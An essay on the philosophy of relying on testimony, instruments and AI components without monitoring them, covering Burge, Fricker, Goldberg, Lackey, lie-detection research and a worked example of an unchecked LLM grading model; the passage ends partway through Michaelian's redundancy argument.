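# Relying on Instruments, Testimony and AI Components without Monitoring Them

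## What does it mean to rely on a source without monitoring it?

People get most of their beliefs from sources they do not check while using them. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century over what makes this acceptable when the source is another person. The same question arises for instruments and, more recently, for software that sends a task to a trained AI model and acts on whatever the model returns.

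A traveller in a foreign city asks a stranger the way to her hotel. He tells her it is three blocks down the road, and she sets off. A nurse takes a patient's temperature with an ear thermometer, reads 38.9 °C and writes the figure on the chart. A developer builds a pipeline, an automated process with several steps, in which a language model marks answers as right or wrong and later steps use marks that nobody has looked at. The language model is an AI component, a trained model that does one step of a pipeline. The traveller could ask a second passer-by, the nurse could use another thermometer, and the developer could read the answers. Usually they do none of this, and few people would blame the traveller or the nurse, though it is less clear whether the developer should be excused.

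### Epistemic dependence

When someone relies on an instrument, testimony or an AI component, whether their belief or decision is justified depends on work that another person or a device has done. This is called epistemic dependence. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) formulates the human version as a layman B having good reasons to believe that an expert A has good reasons to believe some claim p.

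B's reasons are unusual because they concern A and add no evidence for p. If B learns that A has studied whether smoking causes lung cancer, the case that it does is no stronger, since A's evidence was already part of it. Hardwig counts B's belief as rational even if B cannot repeat, judge or even understand A's inquiry. Otherwise, he argues, a very large share of the beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture came to know more. B can't escape this dependence on others by checking on A, because if he asks other physicians whether a cardiologist is any good, he then depends on them as well.

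Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a 1983 particle-physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then divided the analysis, measuring 300,000 events to isolate 47. Many of its authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper.

Hardwig wrote about people. A thermometer has no reasons for anything, so only the first half of his formula extends to devices. The nurse has good reasons to think that the thermometer's readings follow the patient's temperature. But Hardwig also held that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence for p, and there may be no such person for a temperature reading, or for a mark on an answer that no human has read. Any warrant has to come from facts about the device and from what people know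 about it.

### Warrant, reliance and defeaters

Warrant is whatever makes it epistemically right to hold a belief or rely on a source, and it comes in two kinds, justification and entitlement. A detective who believes that Smith is guilty because of the fingerprints and the motive has a justification, since she has reasons and could state them. Someone who looks up and believes that there is a bright screen ahead could seldom give an argument for that belief, yet it seems right to hold it. Philosophers who accept entitlements say that this person has one, which is a warrant that its owner need not be able to grasp or state. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* gives both examples and compares entitlement to the right to vote, which a citizen has whether or not she knows it.

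This usage comes from Tyler Burge (1993), who has since changed his formulation substantially (Graham and Pedersen 2020, *Recent Work on Epistemic Entitlement*). Many other writers use "justification" for both kinds, so a dispute over whether a belief is "justified" may be partly about what the word means.

To rely on a source is to act or believe as if its output were correct. Trust involves more than reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* takes up Annette Baier's test, which distinguishes the two by how people can react when things go wrong. Someone who trusted a person can feel betrayed, but someone who relied on an alarm clock can only be disappointed. Reliance does not require confidence. On Richard Holton's account, relying on something to happen means planning on it, and people can plan on things they have doubts about.

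Monitoring also affects trust and reliance differently. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of A, who trusts B to drive straight home from work but then secretly follows the car. A has apparently stopped trusting B, whereas someone who tests a thermometer can still rely on it. So there can be a reason not to check on a person that has nothing to do with their accuracy, and that reason doesn't seem to apply to instruments. "Reliance" is the safer word for AI components because it implies nothing about goodwill.

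Philosophers disagree about what warrants reliance. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if the process that formed it tends to yield true beliefs. Alvin Goldman gave the landmark version in 1979. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), the share of true beliefs must be well above 50% but need not reach 100%, and the theory leaves the exact threshold vague. David Armstrong had earlier compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. For a reliabilist, the nurse's belief is justified if her thermometer and eyesight are reliable, whether or not she can explain why.

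Laurence BonJour objects with the case of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it, or that anyone could. Through this power, Norman comes to believe that the President is in New York. BonJour thinks the belief is unjustified, even though its source is reliable. A developer is in a position much like Norman's if their grading model happens to be accurate but they have never tested it and know nothing about how well such models grade.

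The main dispute about testimony, meaning anything one person tells another, is whether a hearer needs positive reasons to believe a speaker. Reductionists think so, and add that those reasons can't themselves come from testimony. Anti-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe a speaker by default, unless there is reason not to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* credits the labels to C. A. J. Coady in 1973 and traces the positions to David Hume and Thomas Reid. Hume held that people properly believe reports because they have seen reports match the facts. Reid answered that children believe what they hear before they have any such experience. Anti-reductionists treat testimony as a basic source. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology*, a person may take such a source's reliability for granted when there are no reasons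 for doubt, as most people do with their eyesight.

The traveller's case favours the anti-reductionist, because it seems right for her to believe the stranger even though she knows almost nothing about him. A reductionist can reply that the setting gives her some reason to believe him. Other cases favour the reductionist. For example, someone who believes an anonymous blogger merely because he has no reason not to looks gullible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* includes both cases. It also distinguishes global reductionists, who ask for reasons to think that testimony is generally reliable, from local reductionists, who ask for reasons to think that this speaker is reliable on this occasion. Developers can likewise distinguish knowing that language models generally grade well from knowing that this model grades these answers well.

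Reductionists and anti-reductionists both allow that a defeater, a reason that counts against a belief or its source, can remove the belief's warrant. In the usual example, a visitor to a factory believes that some widgets are blue because they look blue, and then hears that a blue light is shining on them. The widgets may still be blue, but their appearance is no longer a good reason to think so. John Pollock calls this an undercutting defeater. A rebutting defeater would be a reason to think that the widgets are not blue, such as seeing that one looks a different colour in daylight. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* sets out the distinction.) If a model marks an answer "right", a rebutting defeater might be an expert's verdict that the answer is wrong, and an undercutting one might be the discovery that the model passes nearly every long answer.

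Philosophers disagree about whether a defeater must be a mental state. Some count the blue light itself as a defeater, so the visitor lacks knowledge even if she never learns of the light, though her belief may still be justified. Others count only mental states, such as her belief that the light is there. The disagreement matters for unmonitored sources because someone who doesn't monitor a source seldom learns of evidence against it. If only mental states can be defeaters, a developer can protect her warrant by not opening the log file, which seems too easy.

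The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* retells an example from Gilbert Harman. You rightly believe that your friend Donald is in Italy. As a prank, he has arranged for you to receive letters saying he is in San Francisco, and they are lying unopened in your pile of mail. On one view, the letters already deprive you of knowledge because the evidence is so close at hand. A log of marks that anyone on the team could open is a fairly close parallel. Some anti-reductionists, including Goldberg and Henderson, require a hearer to be on the lookout for defeaters as well as to have none. Elizabeth Fricker requires hearers to monitor speakers for signs of untrustworthiness.

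### Four things that "checking" can mean

Disputes about whether a source needs checking often run together activities that cost different amounts and catch different faults.

- Vetting is checking a source before putting it to use. A hospital compares a thermometer with a known standard before it reaches the ward. A developer runs the grading model on answers that people have already marked.
- Monitoring is staying sensitive, while a source is in use, to signs that it or its output is wrong. In the full form it covers every output, as when a listener watches a speaker throughout, or a person reviews each mark before the pipeline uses it.
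- An audit sample is a random subset of outputs that someone checks in order to estimate how often the source errs. It is a partial form of monitoring.
- Responding to trouble means acting on a problem that comes to one's notice, without having gone looking for it. Hardwig's scientists do this: they repeat a colleague's experiment only if it is important and something about it seems "fishy".

From here on, a source is unmonitored when no person or system watches every output, though all the other kinds of checking may be present. For example, a hospital can test its thermometers before use, retest a few at random each month, and withdraw any that a nurse complains about, while nobody verifies an individual reading, such as 38.9 °C.

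The nurse sees every reading, which gives her a protection the developer lacks. If the thermometer showed 25 °C for a patient who was sitting up and talking, she would notice the error even though she had not set out to check anything. The traveller would likewise notice if the stranger pointed out to sea. In the developer's pipeline, an absurd mark passes from one program to the next without anyone seeing it. She would learn of a problem only indirectly, perhaps from a customer's complaint or an average that jumps overnight to 100%. So "I would notice if something went wrong" may be true of the nurse and false of the developer, even if both say it sincerely and neither plans to check.

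### A grading model whose marks nobody reads

The figures in the developer's case are invented for illustration. Her company has two versions of a product that answers customers' questions, A and B. Each day a grading model marks 10,000 answers, 5,000 from each version, as right or wrong. The company ships the version with the higher share of "right" marks. Nobody reads the marks. The model is also opaque to the developer, meaning she cannot know the steps in its working that bear on whether a mark is correct.

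The developer may well have vetted the model. Vetting goes out of date through drift, which is a change in the error rate after the test because the source, its inputs or its use has changed. For example, the product team might rewrite version B so that its answers no longer resemble those in the test. She might add an audit sample by having a colleague read 200 marked answers a day. If the colleague finds 16 wrong marks, the estimated error rate is 8%, give or take about four percentage points. The developer then knows roughly how often the model errs, but not which of the other 9,800 marks are wrong.

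Three things might now need support, and the first is belief in a single mark. Suppose that 92% of the model's marks are correct before any filtering, a share called its base rate. Without other evidence, it is reasonable to be 92% confident in any one mark, and a reliabilist might or might not consider that high enough to support belief. But the figure is an average over all kinds of question, and the model could be far less accurate on some.

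Belief in the average is another matter. Let p be the share of answers that really are right, a the share of wrong answers that the model passes, and b the share of right answers that it fails. The share marked "right" is then

m = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

If p = 80%, a = 20% and b = 5%, the model gets 8% of its marks wrong, or 800 a day if the same rates hold for both versions. But m is exactly 80%, because the 400 wrong answers it passes balance the 400 right answers it fails. If the model improves so that it never fails a right answer, while a stays at 20%, its error rate falls to 4% but the average becomes less accurate, rising to 84%. So we can have good warrant for each mark without good warrant for the average, and vice versa.

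The shipping decision depends on comparing the two versions. If a and b are the same for both, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (1 − a − b). In the example, a real lead of two points shrinks to one and a half, but the better version still scores higher, apart from sampling noise. Suppose instead that version B is slightly worse, with 78% of its answers right, and that the model passes 35% of its wrong answers, instead of 20%, because they are long and fluent. B then scores 81.8% against A's 80%, and the developer ships the worse version. Marking more answers would reduce the noise but not this kind of error. The developer most needs warrant for believing that the model makes its mistakes at similar rates on both versions. She can't infer this from the model's overall accuracy or from a correct average for one version.

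Whether she is justified in acting also depends on the stakes. If shipping the worse version would do nine times as much harm as shipping the better one would do good, she should be more than 90% confident that the winner is better before she ships it. If she can restore the old version within the hour, she can ship with much less confidence. Because reliance is a matter of planning, she can reasonably act on marks she half doubts if she has prepared for them to be wrong, much as a parent who lends a teenager the car may take out extra insurance. But reasons for acting on the average do not justify acting on single marks. If the company also blocked every answer marked "wrong" from reaching a customer, it would block 400 good answers a day in the case where the average was exactly right.

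## Must a hearer monitor a speaker in order to know from testimony?

The traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel doesn't check his answer, but she may well watch him while he gives it. If he smirked at a friend, or looked blank when she named the street, she would probably ask someone else. Suppose instead that she isn't watching and would have believed him whatever he did, but he is honest, knows the area and gives her the right directions. Philosophers disagree about whether she then knows where the hotel is.

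### Burge's Acceptance Principle

On one view, a hearer can know from testimony without monitoring the speaker, because she needs no reason to believe him as long as she has no good reason not to. Burge (1993), in *Content Preservation*, calls this the Acceptance Principle. If someone presents a claim as true and the hearer finds it intelligible, she is entitled to accept it unless there are stronger reasons not to. Burge thinks that people have the same kind of warrant for relying on perception, memory and reasoning. The phrase "presents as true" is deliberately loose, and Graham notes that Burge prefers it to the narrower "asserts".

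Burge argues that a hearer who understands a message may presume that it has a rational source, because producing an intelligible message takes rational abilities. Reason is a guide to truth, so the hearer may also presume that what a rational source presents as true is true, until he has a reason to think otherwise. This principle is supposed to hold a priori, without relying on the hearer's experience of how often people tell the truth, so it would cover even a person's first conversation.

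The move from "rational" to "truthful" is the weak point, because a clever liar can be as rational as an honest speaker. Batoon, in *Unified Agency, Rational Lies, and the Murderers at the Door*, calls this the rational deception objection and answers it by arguing that lying is never rational, a position with roots in Kant's prohibition on lying. That is a strong claim to need in order to justify accepting something as ordinary as directions. A more modest reply is that the presumption of truth is only a default, which an obvious motive to lie overrides. This reply leaves open what happens when the speaker has a motive to lie that the hearer hasn't noticed.

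Burge (1997), replying to his critics David Christensen and Hilary Kornblith in *Interlocution, perception, and memory*, says that only reasons available to a person can override the person's entitlement. The person doesn't have to know that there are no such reasons or rule them out in advance, and may even lack the concept of a stronger reason. Herbert (2025), in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, takes "available" to mean that the hearer has the reason and can access it. On that reading, a hearer loses nothing by failing to monitor the speaker.

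"Available" can be read broadly. In Harman's example, the unopened letters about Donald are available in the sense that they are in your pile of mail. If evidence like that counts, the traveller could lose her entitlement because of a smirk in plain view that she missed. She would still keep it whenever there was no smirk. A monitoring requirement is more demanding, since she can fail it even when the stranger's behaviour is impeccable.

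### Fricker's charge of gullibility

Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, argues against the view that a hearer may presume any speaker to be trustworthy, without evidence, unless special circumstances defeat the presumption. She attributes this view to C. A. J. Coady and the Nyaya school of classical Indian philosophy, and calls it "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". Everyone who can speak a language knows that people lie and make honest mistakes, and that on some subjects they do so quite often. If a good share of the members of a class lack a feature, it is unreasonable to conclude that one of them has it merely because it belongs to the class. So the fact that someone said something can't be enough reason to believe it.

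Defenders of the presumption argue that people obviously learn things from testimony, though hearers usually can't get independent confirmation that a speaker is trustworthy. If hearers needed that confirmation, they would learn almost nothing, so they must have a right to do without it. Fricker accepts that people learn from testimony but denies that confirmation is out of reach. She agrees that nobody could show, without relying on testimony, that testimony in general is reliable, because everyone learned to speak by simply believing adults. But she argues that a hearer needs to know only that this utterance is sincere and that the speaker is competent on the point, meaning that if he sincerely asserted it, it would be true.

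A speaker's sincerity and competence are ordinary facts about one person on one occasion. To hear some noises as an assertion, a hearer must already credit the speaker with certain beliefs and aims, and Fricker asks her to do a little more of this interpretation. Insincerity often shows in the voice or manner, so the hearer may take a speaker to be sincere unless she observes signs of duplicity. Competence is harder to judge, because someone who is honestly mistaken looks much like someone who is right. Fricker therefore lets the hearer assume competence by default only on subjects where people are nearly always right, such as their own name, what they had for breakfast, or a familiar object in front of them. The hearer can take a stranger's word that he had eggs this morning, but she needs to know something about his expertise if he says that interest rates will rise.

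Both defaults require the hearer to monitor the speaker throughout. For Fricker, this means that the hearer would register any signs that the speaker was untrustworthy, and would believe him less readily as a result. She says that this doesn't require an MI5-style vetting. Most of the monitoring is unconscious, and afterwards the hearer may be able to say only that the speaker "seemed perfectly normal". Since the requirement is for a disposition, a hearer can meet it without ever noticing anything.

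The standard example of someone who lacks the disposition comes from Sanford Goldberg's *Anti-Individualism* (2007). Polyanna is so naive that it never crosses her mind that a speaker might be lying or mistaken. In Herbert's retelling, a woman called Erika tells Polyanna something she has no reason to doubt. On Herbert's reading of Burge, Polyanna is therefore entitled to believe it, and if Erika knows it, Polyanna now knows it too. But Polyanna would have believed Erika even with an excellent reason not to. Goldberg thinks any adequate theory has to count her belief as unjustified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar case from Jennifer Lackey, in which Quinn is infatuated with his friend Kevin and believes everything he says. Kevin truthfully tells Quinn, "I'm moving to Brooklyn." Lackey holds that Kevin knows this but Quinn does not.

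Most people will agree that there is something wrong with Polyanna and Quinn, but it is less clear that there is something wrong with each of their beliefs. A driver who never looks in her mirrors is a bad driver even when the road is empty, but she does get home. A defender of Burge can say that knowing is like getting home, and that Polyanna's bad habit did no harm this time. Fricker and Goldberg think that knowing is more like driving well. The example doesn't settle which comparison is right, but it does show that defenders of the anti-monitoring view have to accept that someone with Polyanna's habit can still know.

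### Can an anti-reductionist require monitoring?

Fricker argues for reductionism, the view that a hearer needs positive reasons to believe a speaker, from the need for monitoring. She claims that a hearer must monitor the speaker to avoid being gullible, and that only reductionism can give monitoring an important role. In *Monitoring and anti-reductionism in the epistemology of testimony*, Goldberg and Henderson (2006) argue that her argument fails. As anti-reductionists, they don't require positive reasons, but they do require the hearer to be sensitive to defeaters, meaning that she would respond to a reason to doubt the speaker if there were one. Polyanna isn't sensitive in this way, so she lacks knowledge on their view too.

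Having reasons to think that a speaker is trustworthy is different from being disposed to notice reasons to think that he isn't. Perception offers a clearer example. The factory visitor who sees blue widgets would change her mind if she noticed a blue light shining on them. In a normal factory, though, seeing the widgets is what warrants her belief. Her alertness is a safeguard, and it doesn't imply that she relies on "the lighting here is normal" as a premise. Goldberg's own comparison is with memory. Adler's review of *Anti-Individualism* explains that Goldberg points to a mechanism that automatically and unconsciously exposes false memories when they don't cohere with the rest. Someone can have such a mechanism without independent evidence that her memory is reliable.

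Fricker replied in the same journal issue, in *Varieties of anti-reductionism about testimony* (2006). Her earlier paper had already argued against combining a presumptive right with a duty to stay alert. The point of a presumptive right, Fricker wrote there, is to excuse the hearer from epistemic work, and a hearer who must always look for signs that the speaker is untrustworthy has not been excused from it. Such a hearer is assessing the speaker, and trustworthiness is the "default position" within that assessment, the verdict to reach if no such signs appear. By this standard, what Goldberg and Henderson call a presumption is an assessment of the speaker.

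Part of this dispute is about a label. On everyday subjects, the two hearers would behave in exactly the same way. Both would believe what people tell them, stay alert, and stop believing if something looks wrong. But Fricker and the anti-reductionists do differ in at least three real ways, none of which is about whether to monitor.

Fricker disagrees with Goldberg and Henderson about what the hearer has to understand. Fricker thinks that a person who knows something must be able to defend it, so the hearer has to grasp that speakers can be wrong and be able to say, if challenged, that this one seemed trustworthy. Goldberg and Henderson require only that the hearer function in the right way. They also disagree about range. A general presumptive right covers every subject, whereas Fricker presumes by default that speakers are competent only on subjects where people are nearly always right.

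The third difference is the source of the default. Burge derives it from what it is to present something intelligible as true. Fricker thinks it holds only because nearly all utterances that seem sincere are in fact sincere. If that stopped being true in some community, hearers there would lose the default. She thinks the community's language might still work perfectly well, since people use language for many things besides passing on accurate information.

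So Goldberg and Henderson seem to be right on the narrow point that the need for monitoring doesn't prove reductionism. Someone can accept that hearers must monitor and still take either side on all three questions.

In *Doxastic Justification and Testimonial Beliefs*, Smith gives another argument against anti-reductionism. He argues that people cannot help drawing on a background of memories, experiences and other beliefs when they accept what someone says, so their belief never rests on the speaker's word alone. That may be true of human psychology, but Herbert warns against inferring too quickly from what hearers do to what knowledge requires. People tend to pull a strange face when they open a tight jar, but the jar would open without it. Smith can answer that the background, unlike the strange face, is part of what the belief is based on. But he would still have to show that a belief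 needs this extra support, as well as usually having it.

### Watching the speaker and checking the claim

"Monitoring" covers two activities, and a hearer can do one without the other. We can call it strong monitoring when she is sensitive to signs that the speaker is insincere or doesn't know what he is talking about, and weak monitoring when she is sensitive only to whether his claim fits with what she already believes.

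Fricker requires strong monitoring. The signs she has in mind are familiar, and *Anti-Individualism* also includes something like a condition that hearers recognise them. Lackey, in a passage that *Deception detection research* quotes, lists nervousness, lack of eye contact and confused behaviour. Whether people can catch liars by such signs is an empirical question. Herbert describes two other accounts of how strong monitoring might work. Peter Graham proposes a set of filters that respond to a speaker's track record, his manner and the coherence of what he says. Dan Sperber and colleagues propose mental mechanisms for "epistemic vigilance" that guard against being misinformed. Some of these may draw on the abilities people use to choose partners for cooperation and to look out for cheats.

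Goldberg suggests that weak monitoring might be what makes a hearer sensitive to defeaters. In this kind of monitoring, unconscious processes constantly compare incoming testimony with the hearer's beliefs. If they detect a conflict, she may think about it consciously, and may then reject the testimony or revise her earlier beliefs.

Watching a speaker's manner and checking a claim against one's own beliefs catch different errors. Suppose the stranger, as a joke, falsely tells the traveller that the museum beside her hotel closes at four. She has no beliefs about its opening hours that could conflict with the claim, so only his face or voice could reveal the deception. Now suppose he sincerely tells her that the river is north of them, when she crossed it ten minutes ago on her way north. His manner gives no sign of the mistake, so only her own beliefs can reveal it.

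Fricker has a further reason for judging a speaker's reliability separately from the plausibility of the report. If a reliable friend reports a flying saucer, the hearer has to weigh her friend's word against everything she knows about the sky. She should give that word the weight it had before the friend mentioned saucers. If she first trusts her friend less because the story is incredible, and then weighs that reduced trust against the story's incredibility, she counts the same evidence twice.

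Weak monitoring is easy to require because almost everyone does it, but it protects people least on subjects they know nothing about, where they most need testimony. A hearer who did nothing else would believe even a very shifty speaker as long as he kept to topics that were new to her. She would be better off than Polyanna, but weak monitoring does little to remove the worry about gullibility.

### Children, strangers and an alien diary

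A father tells his two-year-old that there is milk in the fridge, and she believes him. It seems absurd to deny that she knows it. Burge can accept that she does, because he doesn't require a hearer to understand what a reason for doubt would be. Fricker's view makes this harder to accept. She describes a "simple truster", who believes whatever she understands and has no idea that a speaker could be wrong, and says that children plausibly go through this stage. A simple truster can't defend her beliefs, so by Fricker's standard she doesn't know what people tell her. In a footnote, Fricker asks whether this is unkind to children, and suggests that anyone who finds it too harsh may really be objecting to the idea that knowledge requires justification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she later (1995) required positive reasons only of adults.

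Anti-reductionists who require sensitivity to defeaters have a version of the same problem, since a two-year-old isn't good at noticing reasons to doubt what she is told. Research on child development suggests that children become more critical between the ages of three and four. Before that, their guardians do much of the screening for them, by keeping unreliable people away and correcting the children when they repeat something false. In Adler's account, Goldberg answers the problem by counting this protection as part of the child's way of forming beliefs. The child can then know things from testimony if her guardians are vigilant, but may not otherwise.

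This is plausible as an account of how children stay well informed, but it weakens the case against Polyanna. If other people's vigilance can substitute for a child's, it is hard to see why it couldn't substitute for an adult's. Polyanna could start to gain knowledge from testimony by moving in with a sister who kept liars away from her. Goldberg could accept that result or explain why only children may rely on other people's vigilance. Accepting it seems better, but then the requirement is that someone monitor the speaker, and that person need not be the hearer.

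The traveller who asks a stranger for directions is usually a problem case for reductionists, though Tim Kenyon replies on their behalf that she can draw on the setting. Fricker could add that people nearly always get the layout of their own neighbourhood right, so the default applies. But the traveller must also monitor the stranger, and in a foreign city she may mistake good manners for evasiveness or miss a joke that any local would recognise. If "she would register the signs" means all the signs there might be, many tourists fail Fricker's test. They pass if it means only the signs the hearer can recognise, but so does someone who can recognise hardly any. Anyone confident that tourists learn the way by asking should probably prefer the second reading and admit that the requirement is then quite weak.

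Other conversations between strangers seem to require more of the hearer. A detective shouldn't simply believe an uncooperative witness, and a recruiter shouldn't simply believe an applicant who claims to have relevant experience. *On testimonial knowledge and its functions* (Croce 2022) discusses John Greco's attempt to explain the contrast. Greco thinks testimony has two functions. When it brings new information into a community, as with the witness and the applicant, the hearer is a gatekeeper and needs evidence about the speaker. When it passes around information the community already has, as when a teacher tells her class that France is in Europe, the hearer needs no such evidence.

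Croce objects that the answer depends on where one draws the community's boundary. If the witness and the detective both belong to the city, the detective is only passing on what another member already knew. The traveller's case raises the same difficulty, since the stranger's community already knows where her hotel is but hers does not. The applicant and detective cases have a simpler explanation that needs no special rule for gatekeepers. Any recruiter is aware that the applicant has a motive to exaggerate, which is a defeater. A mistake by the detective could put the wrong person in prison, and Fricker says that people are less ready to accept a claim without checking the speaker's credentials when a lot depends on it.

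Lackey's alien diary case is a problem for the view that a hearer needs no positive reason to believe testimony. In it, you see some aliens drop a notebook that says, in what appears to be English, that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. You have no evidence that this is false or that the aliens are unreliable, but it would still be irrational to believe it. The obvious explanation is that you have no reason to think it true. You can't tell whether the notebook is a diary, a novel or a language exercise, or whether aliens keep honest diaries.

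It is hard to say whether a monitoring requirement gives the right answer about the alien's notebook, because that depends on what counts as a defeater. However alert you are, a notebook has no tone of voice, and you don't know what an insincere alien's writing looks like. If a defeater is a reason you actually have, you are sensitive to defeaters, because you would respond to any that came to mind. You then meet the requirement, which is the wrong result. If defeaters include facts you have no way of recognising, you rightly fail, but a tourist who can't read the local signs may fail too. Fricker's theory handles the case better, because her defaults rest on what we know about people, and we have no such knowledge of aliens.

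Perrine (2014) argues in *In defense of non-reductionism in the epistemology of testimony* that Lackey's counterexample fails. Anti-reductionists can reply that the Acceptance Principle covers only what the hearer finds intelligible. Marks that look like English may not mean to an alien what they would mean to us, so perhaps you haven't understood the notebook. But this reply fails if we change the story so that you have good evidence that the aliens learned English and use it as we do. You still wouldn't know whether they tell the truth, and believing them would look almost as rash.

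### Lackey's hybrid view

On Lackey's own theory, warrant depends on both the hearer and the speaker. The hearer needs some positive reasons that don't come from testimony, but these can be much weaker than reductionists usually demand. They only have to make it not irrational to rely on the speaker. The rest of the warrant comes from the speaker, who must in fact be a reliable reporter. Given the verdict on Quinn, the hearer must also be someone who would take counterevidence seriously if there were enough of it.

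The view does well on the hard cases. The traveller knows a little about how people in the street respond to a polite question, and that is enough if the stranger is in fact reliable. The reader of the alien notebook doesn't have even that much. A small child may have a little, if the reasons can be slight enough. But it is debatable whether a two-year-old has reasons at all, and a critic could say that Lackey has only weakened the old objection.

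On Lackey's view, hearers can't always tell whether their beliefs are justified. Imagine two travellers who have the same evidence, are equally alert and hear the same words, one from a stranger who knows the area and the other from someone confident but ignorant who happens to be right. Only the first has a justified belief, and neither can tell from the conversation which of them she is. A reliabilist won't find this odd, since the same is true of two nurses when one has unknowingly picked up a faulty thermometer. On Fricker's view, a hearer has more control over whether she is justified, but she needs much more evidence.

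The table compares what the main views ask of an adult hearer who has no reason to doubt the speaker.

| View | Positive reasons to believe the speaker | Monitoring | Can Polyanna know what Erika tells her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burge | None | None | Yes, on Herbert's reading |
| Fricker | Grounds for sincerity and competence; on everyday subjects, it is enough that an alert hearer finds no bad signs | Strong, throughout the exchange | No |
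| Goldberg and Henderson | None | Sensitivity to defeaters | No |
| Goldberg (2007) | None | Sensitivity to defeaters, perhaps through checks of coherence | No |
| Graham | None | Filters for manner, track record and coherence | No, on Herbert's reading |
| Lackey | Enough to make reliance not irrational; the speaker must also be reliable | The hearer must be responsive to counterevidence | No, if she is like Quinn |

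## Does monitoring make testimony more reliable?

Fricker and Goldberg deny that Polyanna, who would believe anyone whatever they said or did, can gain knowledge from testimony. An obvious reason to agree is that hearers who monitor speakers should end up with fewer false beliefs. Psychologists have tested part of this claim for decades and found that people are bad at telling lies from truths by watching and listening. Several philosophers have concluded that a hearer's beliefs can be reliable even if she doesn't monitor speakers.

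### How well people spot lies

The standard evidence is *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), a statistical summary of 206 published and unpublished reports in which 24,483 people judged whether messages from 4,435 speakers were truths or lies. In a typical study, about 40 judges each received 16 messages, each from a different stranger and just under a minute long. Usually half of the messages were lies, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The judges were right 54% of the time on average. They recognised 61% of the truths and just over 47% of the lies.

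Bond and DePaulo point out that this ability to detect lies is slight but real, and larger than about 60% of the effects that social psychologists study. But it is of little practical use. Police officers, judges, psychiatrists and other supposed experts did no better than other people who judged the same messages. People who could see the speaker but not hear him did barely better than chance, which is evidence against the popular belief that liars give themselves away by how they look. Graham's *Deception detection research* describes a survey of 4,840 people in 75 countries, in which nearly two thirds said that liars avert their gaze.

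Fricker has objected that people may be bad at detecting lies in a laboratory but good at it in ordinary life, just as the errors of a brain in a vat would cast no doubt on normal eyesight. Graham replies that the studies in the meta-analysis include lies by murderers, to lovers and in criminal interrogations, and that accuracy stays near 50% even when the stakes are high. He also argues that high stakes make honest people look dishonest, as when Desdemona told Othello the truth but looked guilty because she was so afraid he wouldn't believe her. Graham's reply works well against the complaint that the lies in these studies are trivial, but less well against the complaint that the judges had too little to go on.

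Judges in these experiments called about 56% of messages true. The tendency to believe people whether or not they are honest is called truth bias. It helps produce the veracity effect, in which people judge truths more accurately than lies. Similarly, someone who can't predict the tosses of a fair coin but usually calls "heads" will get a larger share of the heads right than of the tails.

If people judge truths more accurately than lies, their overall accuracy should rise when more of the speakers are honest. Levine, Park and McCornack tested this in a 1999 experiment, which Herbert describes. They recorded two students making six true statements and six deceptive ones, then deleted some to make three sequences of eight statements that were 25%, 50% and 75% honest. As they had predicted, accuracy was highest in the 75% sequence and lowest in the 25% one. The experiment used only two speakers,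 but *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, by Levine, Clare and colleagues, reports the same pattern in three later experiments with live interaction, whether the judge took part in the conversation or only watched.

The rise in accuracy doesn't mean that the judges became more perceptive. Let h be the share of statements that are honest, t the share of honest statements that a judge accepts, and d the share of lies that she catches. The share of her verdicts that are right is

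ht + (1 − h)d.

With the meta-analysis's figures of t = 0.61 and d = 0.47, she is right about 51% of the time when a quarter of the statements are honest and 58% when three quarters are. She is equally good at spotting lies in both cases, but her accuracy is higher in the second because more of the statements are honest, and she judges those correctly more often than lies. Someone who accepted everything would be right 25% of the time in the first case and 75% in the second. By this measure, accepting everything is more accurate than the average judge once more than about 55% of statements are honest.

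### What the hearer gains by filtering

Counting all of the verdicts is a little unfair to monitoring. A hearer who rejects a statement may simply form no belief about the matter, and reliabilists care about the beliefs that people do form. So we should ask what share of the statements she accepts are true. If we treat every honest statement as true and every lie as false for now, the share is

ht / (ht + (1 − h)(1 − d)).

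When half of the statements are honest, monitoring raises the share from 50% to about 54%. Bond and DePaulo measured this case directly and also found 54%. When 90% are honest, monitoring raises it from 90% to 91%.

The gain is small because monitoring lets through similar proportions of truths (61%) and lies (53%). It multiplies the odds that an accepted statement is true by the ratio of these two figures, about 1.15. If those odds are nine to one without monitoring, they are a little over ten to one with it.

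Monitoring makes the hearer reject many more truths than lies. Out of 1,000 statements, 900 of them honest, she accepts 549 truths and 53 lies. She rejects 351 truths and 47 lies, which is more than seven truths for every lie. About 88% of the statements she rejects are true, so a speaker she thinks is lying is probably telling the truth.

Few people reject 39% of the true statements they hear in daily life. Bond and DePaulo suspect that the experiments understate how trusting we are, because judges have to ask whether each speaker is lying, which people rarely do otherwise. A more trusting hearer would reject fewer true statements but also catch fewer lies.

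### The redundancy argument

Michaelian (*In defence of gullibility*, 2010) uses this research to argue against Fricker's requirement that hearers monitor speakers. He compares monitoring with what he calls blind trust, where the hearer assumes that the speaker is honest and competent without checking, unless the hearer already has a reason to think otherwise. Such a hearer is less gullible than Polyanna, who would ignore that reason.

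Michaelian argues that monitoring is no better than blind trust, because it is reliable only where most speakers are honest, and blind trust is reliable there too. He also argues that monitoring does little to make a hearer's beliefs sensitive, meaning that she would not have held them if they had been false. A hearer who accepts 53% of lies would quite possibly have believed a given speaker even if he had been lying.

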